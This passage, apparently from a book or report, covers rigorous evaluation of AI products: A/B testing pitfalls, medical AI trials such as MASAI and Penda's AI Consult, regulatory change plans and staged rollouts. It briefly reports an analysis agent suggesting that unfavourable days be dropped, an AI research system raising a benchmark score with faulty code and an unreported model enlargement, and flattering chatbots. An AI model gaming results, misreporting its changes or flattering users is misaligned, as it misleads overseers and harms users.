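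Sequential tests allow a team to check results repeatedly during an experiment. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) proposed a kind that remains valid however often the team checks. Adobe provides a related method on its testing platform, described in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023). If the team has a deadline, such a test requires stronger evidence than necessary, because it also guards against checks after the deadline, which will never happen.

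A group sequential test avoids this by planning for a limited number of looks at the results. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for Meta. Every day from the fifth, the test estimates the chance that the final result will be good enough to launch. The team launches if that chance is high enough, abandons the change if it is low enough, and otherwise continues until day 17 at the latest. The calculation accounts for returning users, whose data adds less information than data from new users. When the rule was applied to about 2,000 Meta experiments, the average length fell from 14 days to 8, with error rates consistent with their targets.

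This is a large saving, but the rule uses only one metric. A shop that stops on day 8 because sales are up will have little evidence about a harm that takes 24 days to detect. Perini and colleagues found that experimenters often delay after a signal to stop, partly to let the guardrail metrics stabilize. They recommend having software enforce the decision, since continuing after a signal to abandon gives a bad change more chances to pass. It would be safer to set a minimum length based on the slowest guardrail, and to end the test sooner only if there are signs of harm.

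Testing many versions and metrics causes a similar problem. Gong and colleagues put 24 candidates into A/B tests and released two. They tracked 12 metrics and did not adjust the significance levels for the number of candidates or metrics. If 12 metrics were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would appear significant 46% of the time. The released version reduced the number of suggestions that users dismissed by 10%, with a p-value of 0.045, but a strict correction for 12 metrics requires 0.004. The improvement in its response time easily met that threshold. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for multiple comparisons and that choosing candidates by their test results probably inflated the estimates.

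Statistically significant results exaggerate effects most in small tests. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounded corners on web elements raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. With so few visits, a gain had to be about 50% or more to be significant. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. They estimated effects of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant.

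Even well-sized tests produce many false winners if most ideas fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes really help. A test with 80% power finds 80 of them, but about 22 of the 900 useless changes also show a statistically significant improvement by chance, so roughly a fifth of the winners are false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer cite success rates of about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. The best remedy is to test the winner again on new users and use the second estimate. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team repeats any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

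AI agents can hunt for a favourable result in seconds, a search that used to take an analyst hours. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping days on which the new version did badly. Some users asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Meta audits the sessions for these requests, and Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to depend on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed beforehand.

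### Novelty, and users who affect one another

People may use a feature more because it is new, or less because they were used to the old one. If the shop's new assistant raises sales by 6% in its first week and 1% after that, a two-week test will show an average increase of 3.5%. The team can run the test for longer and compare customers' first week with their third, or look separately at new customers, who aren't used to the old version. Early results also vary widely by chance, so a falling estimate doesn't prove that novelty is wearing off.

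An A/B test also assumes that the version one customer gets doesn't affect other customers. Suppose the new assistant is better at offering replacements for broken goods, but stock is limited. Its customers take items that customers of the old assistant would have received, which widens the measured gap between the two versions. After a full release, all customers would compete for that stock using the same assistant, and most of the advantage would disappear.

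*When Does Interference Matter* (2024) shows that if a change pushes everyone's behaviour in the same direction, an ordinary test still has about the intended false positive rate despite interference. The test therefore won't approve many more useless changes of this kind than intended, though it may exaggerate the benefit of a useful one. For a better estimate, the shop can assign whole regions with separate warehouses to one version or the other, or switch everyone between versions on randomly chosen days. Both methods leave far fewer independent units to compare, so the test takes longer.

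### When the metric rises and users are worse off

A perfectly run test can favour a worse product if it measures the wrong thing. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment in which a bug made Microsoft's Bing search engine show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues recommend measuring how often users come back to search, since a good search engine needs fewer queries for each task but attracts more visits.

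Copilot shows the same problem on a smaller scale. When Gong and colleagues tested the final model without changes to the editor, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, but the amount of suggested code that remained after 30 seconds fell by 13%. A team that counted only acceptances would have missed this. Retained code is a better measure, though longer suggestions can also raise it, and programmers may keep code that contains errors. The property site had a stronger check on its extra clicks, because scheduled property visits also rose, by 4.8%.

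Approval is an especially risky metric for assistants that give advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer choosing a model by ratings or return visits would have picked the flattering one. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well with users in an A/B test, but the company later withdrew it because of its flattery.

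Some effects take months to appear. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the immediate effect of advertisements from their effect on users' habits. Google showed two groups different advertisements for a period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. People who had seen more or worse advertisements had learned to ignore them. Google later halved the number of advertisements in mobile search, giving up some immediate revenue.

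*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports a longer test that the music service Pandora ran on nearly 35 million listeners. For 21 months, different groups heard different numbers of advertisements. Those who heard more advertisements listened less, and the drop in listening grew over many months, so a two-week test would have badly underestimated it. Both studies measure use and revenue, which are only indirect evidence of whether people are better off, but they show that a short test can mislead even a company that cares only about revenue.

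The shop could keep a small random group on the old assistant for six months after a release. It could also ask customers a month later whether their problem stayed solved, and count those who have left instead of dropping them from the data. But if it releases new versions every week, the comparison after six months will measure the combined effect of about 26 releases.

### Bundled changes

The shop's first release candidate combined a newer language model with a reworded refund policy. Suppose the model raises the share of solved problems by 3 percentage points and the new wording lowers it by 2. An A/B test of the whole candidate shows a gain of 1 point, so the shop releases both changes, including the harmful wording. The result is accurate for the candidate as a whole, but it gives the team no reason to look for a problem in one of its parts.

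*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes an AI system that proposed and tested changes to the search-ranking model at the travel company Trip.com. In offline tests, people's changes had raised the model's score by 0.118, and the AI's changes raised it by another 0.083. The new model then entered the company's standard release process, in which one A/B test covers many changes at once, so Wu and Hsieh make no claim about its effect on customers. The offline scores can't substitute for that evidence, because they came from single runs and one of the AI's steps was too small to distinguish from noise. The AI also sometimes wrote faulty code that improved the score, for instance by making the model larger without reporting the change.

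Wu and Hsieh call bundling "an industry reality", and the required sample sizes support that claim. At Trip.com, an offline gain of 0.1 has usually meant about 0.1% more bookings. If 5% of users book, detecting a change that small takes about 300 million users in each group. A company that tested every such change separately would release very little. Testing the bundle is also right for the release decision, because customers will get the whole bundle.

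Testing several changes together can mislead a team later, when it decides what to build next or what to withdraw. Gong and colleagues ran one test of their new Copilot model alone and another that added four changes to the editor. The model alone increased dismissed suggestions by 12%, while the combination reduced them by 10%. Without the first test, Microsoft could have credited the model with an improvement that probably came from the editor changes. The two tests used different users at different times, but in another comparison that kept the model fixed, one of the editor changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, reduced dismissals by 22%.

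*Experimentation in Generative AI*, by Akinci and Chiu, describes how Microsoft's C++ team tested two changes to a feature that explains code. Users had asked for faster answers and a way to ask follow-up questions, and the team tested each change in its own experiment. The shop could separate the effects of its two changes with four equal groups: the old assistant, the new model alone, the new wording alone, and both. Half of all customers would have the new model and half the new wording, so the test would estimate each average effect about as precisely as a two-group test of the same total size. Finding out whether the new model's effect depends on the wording would take about four times as many customers.

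### Experiments on people who have not agreed

Users of a website seldom know that they are in an A/B test, whereas patients in a drug trial normally give informed consent. In 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the users' own posts would change. The effects were tiny, but the study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014. The researchers had relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, and the journal issued a statement of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

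The main defence of A/B tests is that companies change their products anyway, and an untested release exposes more people. In the shop's 24-day test, 240,000 customers get the new version. If the harm doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the test causes about 24 extra cases. Releasing to everyone would cause about 48 in the same period. The shop would also have only earlier months for comparison, so it might not realize that the new version was the cause.

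Public attitudes to this defence are mixed. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found across 16 studies that people often disapproved of a randomized comparison even when they accepted giving everyone either option. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found instead that people objected to a company's experiment no more than to its worst treatment. If the second finding is right, making a test acceptable means ensuring that nobody in it gets an unacceptable product.

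The defence is convincing for a version that the company has good reason to release and has already tested offline. It is much weaker for a version that should have had more testing first, because the company could have waited. It also doesn't cover experiments that make a product worse to learn from the result, as Facebook's may have done. Finally, it compares only numbers of people and leaves out consent, though the 24 customers harmed in the shop's test never agreed to take the risk.

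Asking permission can also distort the results. Volunteers may differ from other customers, and people who know they are in an experiment may behave or answer differently, a concern Gong and colleagues raise about their own survey of Copilot users. Testing on simulated customers would avoid experimenting on real people, but Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, point out that such a test is correct only if the simulation meets certain assumptions, which are hardest to justify where simulation would help most.

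For changes to wording or layout, a general notice and an easy way to opt out are probably enough. If a failure could cause harm that the shop can't put right, it should ask customers first or keep that part of the product out of the experiment.

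## Clinical trials and approval of medical AI that keeps changing

Medical researchers usually want to know whether patients do better with a product before they recommend it for wide use. Patient outcomes take much longer to measure than clicks or closed tickets, and the software often changes in the meantime.

### From stored records to patients

Evidence for a medical AI product ideally builds up in five steps. First, developers run the model on stored patient records with known outcomes. Second, in a silent trial, they run it on current patients but hide its output from clinicians, as in a shadow run. Third, a few clinicians use it under close supervision. Fourth, a randomized trial compares patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians don't. Fifth, after wider release, hospitals and the developer monitor it for problems (surveillance). Many products skip some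 of these steps.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model built to predict which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On stored data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the model was run on new patients without affecting their care, its AUC was 0.50. The babies' ages had shifted, as had the proportion with the left or right kidney affected, and the scans came in a different format. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

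A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would act on the output or whether their patients would benefit. Randomized trials can, but they are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends that silent trials measure something closely linked to patients' outcomes.

### A sepsis alarm that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with 4% higher mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so hospitals have good reason to want an early warning. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

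In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, which is a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of this version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

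Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

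The 60% figure excludes patients who already had sepsis in their first hour but had no blood count yet, because the new model gives no usable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% also varied, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

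In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations used the better second version, and more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues measured how well the models predicted sepsis, but did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Nearly five years to test a mammogram reader

The MASAI trial tested AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

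*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an early analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). For the whole trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists did 44% less reading for the AI group.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These show what screening missed, and counting them took another two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading narrowly met the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin, which required the whole confidence interval to be below 1.20.

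The news release, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026), announced that AI reduced these diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that, because its result is also compatible with an 18% increase. It does show that radiologists could read far fewer mammograms without a large rise in missed cancers.

With AI, screening also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%) at the same rate of false alarms. But the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that a later screening would have found, and some may never have caused harm. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers the extra detections a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not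 reached the lymph nodes. This view is reasonable, but only later screening rounds can show how many of the extra detections mattered.

### A clinic tool that changed during its own study

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. In February 2024, it introduced AI Consult, which used an OpenAI language model to comment on a patient's notes when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's staff audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice.

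*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). The advice reached the final notes in 67 cases, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of 100 cases would find no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the panel and the earlier auditors probably used different standards. If only the 37 cases that the panel rated as major concerns are counted, an audit of that size would find none about 8% of the time.

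Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. The new version showed a green tick, a yellow warning that clinicians could open, or a red alert that they had to acknowledge. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and was reluctant to change it. Penda then moved the check to when the clinician finished each part of the notes. Testers also found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, and that the tool required more medical history than a busy clinic could record.

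From January 30, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. Penda kept changing the tool for the first month. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that advice arrived too late because many simultaneous requests slowed the system. This fault had not shown up in earlier tests. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. In March, managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

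*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 of these visits. Independent physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of them. From March on, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The faster software, revised prompts and coaching arrived at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

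The physicians graded notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the record-keeping. They agreed only modestly on what was an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

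*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

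NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment was sensible, because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and only 9% of those treated without it. Still, a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

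The trial suggests that any benefit within two weeks is modest, which the graded notes couldn't have shown. It gives weaker evidence about rare harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but by the 3/n rule, finding no attributed events among 4,693 patients rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,600.

### The tested version and the current one

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result. The AI Consult trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

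If a developer freezes its product until a trial ends, patients go without improvements for years. If it keeps updating the product, the trial results describe a version that patients no longer receive. Changing the version during the trial doesn't help much either, because the result is then an average over several versions.

A new version is usually better overall, but not for every patient. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. Radiologists had detected cancer in 737 of them, and another 200 preceded an interval cancer. The new version raised 58 screen-detected cancers to the top score and lowered 11 from it. It raised 23 interval cancers to the top score and lowered 24 from it. Under MASAI's rules,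 a mammogram that loses its top score is read by one radiologist instead of two.

### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to resolve this conflict with the predetermined change control plan, which is covered in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Manufacturers normally need a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But if the FDA has authorized a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

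According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The testing methods should state which results would permit release.

Suppose a company plans to retrain its mammogram-reading AI on more images without changing what the AI is for. The company promises to run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms and sets three conditions for releasing the new one. The conditions below are invented, but the results come from Larsen and colleagues' data.

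| Share given the top score | Condition for release | Old version | New version | 95% interval for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | Rule out a fall of over 2 points | 87.1% | 93.5% | +4.2 to +8.5 points | Pass |
| Interval cancers | Rule out a fall of over 5 points | 45.0% | 44.5% | −7.2 to +6.2 points | Fail |
| All mammograms | Rule out a rise of over 1 point | 10.16% | 10.71% | +0.3 to +0.8 points | Pass |

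The new version fails because 200 interval cancers are too few to rule out a 5-point loss. If the two versions were equally good, the maker would need about 740 interval cancers for an 80% chance of passing. Finding that many would take about 435,000 mammograms at the Norwegian rate. The plan fixed the 5-point limit before anyone saw the results, so the maker can't now raise it to 8 points, which would let the new version pass.

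Even an update that passed might lead radiologists who trust its score to recall more healthy women. In Larsen and colleagues' data, radiologists had recalled 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer. The old version gave 774 of them the top score, and the new one gave it to 963. The maker would have to check after release whether recalls of healthy women rise. It should also compare every update with the version that went through the trial, because if each update only has to be within 2 points of its predecessor, five updates could lose a total of 10 points without breaking the plan.

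The plan wouldn't cover a new use, such as letting the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. Such plans also suit software that scores mammograms much better than a language model that gives advice, because the language model's maker would struggle to list the changes beforehand. AI Consult didn't need a plan because Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool fell outside its oversight.

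### Matching the evidence to the risk

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which products are worth using. Its evidence standards framework dates from 2018, and an August 2022 update added requirements for AI and for algorithms that keep adapting, according to HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022). The framework sorts products into tiers. Tier A includes software that helps run a health service, such as a staff rota tool, and tier C includes software that diagnoses, treats or guides care.

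NICE's *Evidence standards tables* contain 21 standards, covering design through to deployment. Some apply to every product, while others exempt tier A, which includes products such as staff rota software. Faults in that software can cause problems, but requiring a clinical trial of it would waste money.

NICE can also recommend a product temporarily while its developer collects evidence. *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES* (Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues) describes separate assessments for early use and for routine use. In January 2026, NICE conditionally endorsed eight digital products for people with asthma and gave their developers three years to produce enough evidence for a full recommendation (McCarty, 2026, *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*). The FDA's plan controls changes to a product already on the market, whereas NICE's temporary recommendation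 limits how long a product can rely on limited evidence. A developer could release dozens of versions in three years, though, so it still has to show that the early data apply to the latest one.

### Thin evidence and the cost of waiting

Few medical AI products have been tested in a randomized trial like MASAI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviews the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study, and 12 of those reported a randomized one. Evidence for software that reads eye scans is similarly uneven. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists a randomized trial for LumineticsCore, only tests on past data for OphtAI and two products from MONA.health, and no published evidence for DeepDee.

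A device that hasn't been tested in a trial may still be safe. If software only measures the size of a tumour, comparing its measurements with experts' on stored scans may be enough. The lack of a trial matters much more for software that changes what clinicians do, because its value depends on how they respond.

Supporters of faster release reply that waiting also harms patients. During Penda's rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have AI Consult. The tool, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have helped if the clinician had seen them. They also estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. If that estimate is right, delaying the tool by a year would let those errors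 happen.

One death isn't enough evidence that the tool saves lives, and an infant in the other group died despite similar alerts, which the clinician may not have seen. Delay is harmful only if the product works, and hospitals that quickly adopted Epic's first sepsis model got an alarm that missed most sepsis cases at Michigan. Penda's approach is a good compromise for a tool that leaves decisions to clinicians. A rollout usually takes months, so randomly choosing who gets the tool first adds little delay and provides a comparison group that releasing it to everyone at once would eliminate.

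## Staged rollouts and live monitoring

Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians on the same day. Companies that release software every week usually start with far fewer users and add more as evidence builds up. They need to decide beforehand how many users each stage will include, how long it will last, what result would stop it, and whether a person or a program will do the stopping. Once everyone has the new version, there is usually no comparison group, so the team has to rely on monitoring.

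### Choosing the size and length of each stage

In an ordinary staged rollout, a team watches a measure such as the crash rate and looks for a jump each time more users get the new version. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, report that at Microsoft this reliably revealed only changes of 10% or more, because holidays, weekdays and other releases also affected the measures. They recommend running an A/B test within every stage. If the new version meets conditions the team set beforehand, everyone in that stage gets it and a new test starts in the next stage.

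| Who is in the stage | Users | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and volunteer employees | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no guardrail metric is about 10% worse |
| Employees who use the product regularly | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No guardrail metric is about 10% worse, and use of the product has not fallen |
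| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature's own measures improve, and nothing else gets worse |
| The general public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The main metrics or the feature's own measures improve |

The lengths come from the usual formula for an A/B test, with the effect written as a proportion Δ of the metric's average μ:

n = 16σ²/(Δμ)²

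A team that knows how many users a stage will have can rearrange this to find the smallest change it can detect:

Δ = 4σ/(μ√n)

Suppose customers complain in 5% of the online shop's conversations, so that σ/μ is about 4.4. The 5% canary handles 1,000 conversations a day, and the team compares them with 1,000 from the old version. The smallest rise in complaints the team can detect is to about 8% after one day and to about 6% after a week. Detecting an effect one-twentieth the size takes 400 times as many users, so Microsoft looked for crashes in the early stages and for effects of about 0.5% only in the last stage.

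Adding users to a rollout stage makes changes easier to detect than running the stage longer does. In the first stage for Office, seven days were enough to detect a 10% change in one crash measure. A second week would have added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8%.

Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of Office rollouts from 2018. In the two employee stages, 35% of rollouts significantly changed a guardrail metric, and 79% of those did so within three days. About 30% of rollouts still changed one significantly in the two later stages, which is a good reason not to rely on employees alone. Some of these changes were probably false alarms, because each guardrail adds another chance of one, even at the 1% significance level they used. They also estimated that a second week in the employee stages would have exposed problems in only another 3% of rollouts.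 They assumed that each effect stays the same size, so the estimate leaves out harms that grow over time.

### Checking all the time

A serious fault should stop a rollout long before the end of the week, so companies use sequential tests for rollouts as well as for A/B tests. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe one at Uber. Its confidence interval for the difference between versions extends on each side by

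√[ (V(V + τ)/τ) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V)) ]

Here V is the square of the standard error, α is the accepted rate of false alarms, and τ is a constant the team chooses beforehand based on the effect size it expects. With α at 5%, the formula gives at least about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look. The team therefore needs about 2.4 times as many users to get an equally narrow interval, but it can stop at any moment.

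Averages can hide harm to a small group of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives the example of how long Netflix viewers wait after pressing play. A new version might leave the average wait unchanged while a few people with slow connections wait much longer. The paper's test compares the whole range of waiting times and raises an alarm if, for some time x, there is strong evidence that a smaller share of viewers start watching within x on the new version than on the old one.

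Testing every threshold at once makes a test less sensitive at any one of them. The simplest form of this method puts a margin of √(ln(4/α)/2n) around each group's curve. If the share of viewers who wait over ten seconds rises from 0.1% to 1%, the margins stop overlapping only when each group has about 108,000 viewers. A test of that one threshold needs about 1,100 per group. The broad test is better for problems nobody has anticipated, but a team that already knows which delay is intolerable should also test that delay directly.

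*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change at Meta. Before each larger stage of a rollout, the system compares machines that have the change with similar machines that don't, on measures such as errors and memory use. If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems return to the old version automatically, while others pause and call an engineer. Engineers can test a proposed check on 30 days of past data to see how many real incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

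Over one year, Meta reduced the false positive rate of these checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed a random sample of 500 failed checks and largely confirmed the figure. KL and colleagues don't report whether the checks missed more real faults than before, which matters because loosening every threshold would also have reduced false positives. They found that most teams never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults did more good than helping individual teams write their own.

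The default checks measure things like crashes, but a language model can give a fluent wrong answer without crashing. The shop would have to add its own checks, such as the number of refunds per 100 conversations.

### A failure once in 100,000 requests

A larger product might receive a million requests a day, and a new version might fail dangerously once in 100,000 requests. A 1% stage would handle 10,000 requests a day. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%, in a day and 39% over five days. After a full release, there would be about ten failures a day.

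The example timetable that Zhao and colleagues give for Uber has five stages of one day each. With this failure rate, it would go as follows:

| Day | Share of users | Failures expected that day | Chance of at least one failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A smaller stage reduces the number of failures between the first one and the team's response, although the first failure still takes an average of 100,000 requests to occur. If a customer takes two days to report the problem, a 1% stage will cause about 0.2 further failures in the meantime, and a full release about 20. A stage should therefore last longer than failures usually take to reach the team. In the timetable above, the first failure would most likely happen on day 3, and the report would arrive on day 5,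 when everyone already has the new version.

The condition for stopping a rollout should also depend on the type of failure. For something as serious as a leaked address, the team should halt at the first confirmed case. Halting at the first complaint would be useless because the old version gets complaints too, so the team has to compare the two versions' complaint rates.

### What a small stage can miss

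Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable rollout stage lasts. If the assistant gives customers the wrong deadline for returning goods, they may not find out until the shop rejects their parcel weeks later.

A canary also runs under a lighter load than a full release. A payment system that handles 1% of an agent's requests may time out when it receives all of them. Load can even change a language model's answers. Servers process requests in batches whose size can vary with load, and batch size can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. A different order can change how the numbers are rounded, and so change the answer.

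Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, tested the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions. Running a question alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) for 1% of the questions. Switching between two standard ways of doing the same calculation, at low numerical precision, changed it for 8%. The changes were concentrated where two tokens were almost equally likely. Many are probably harmless, since Wu and Xu counted every changed token, whether or not it led to an error. They recommend setting limits for each type of request and deciding beforehand whether to respond to a breach by logging it, sending those requests to more precise software, or switching back to the reference software.

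A rollout stage can't reveal problems that affect only people outside it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities is still risky to release in all of them, and Waymo's mileage has the same limitation because its taxis have driven only in certain places. Choosing users at random from the whole population helps, but problems affecting small groups remain hard to detect. If one request in 1,000 is in Portuguese, a 1% stage of the larger product receives only ten Portuguese requests a day. The team can include extra Portuguese speakers and look at their results separately.

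### What a rollback leaves behind

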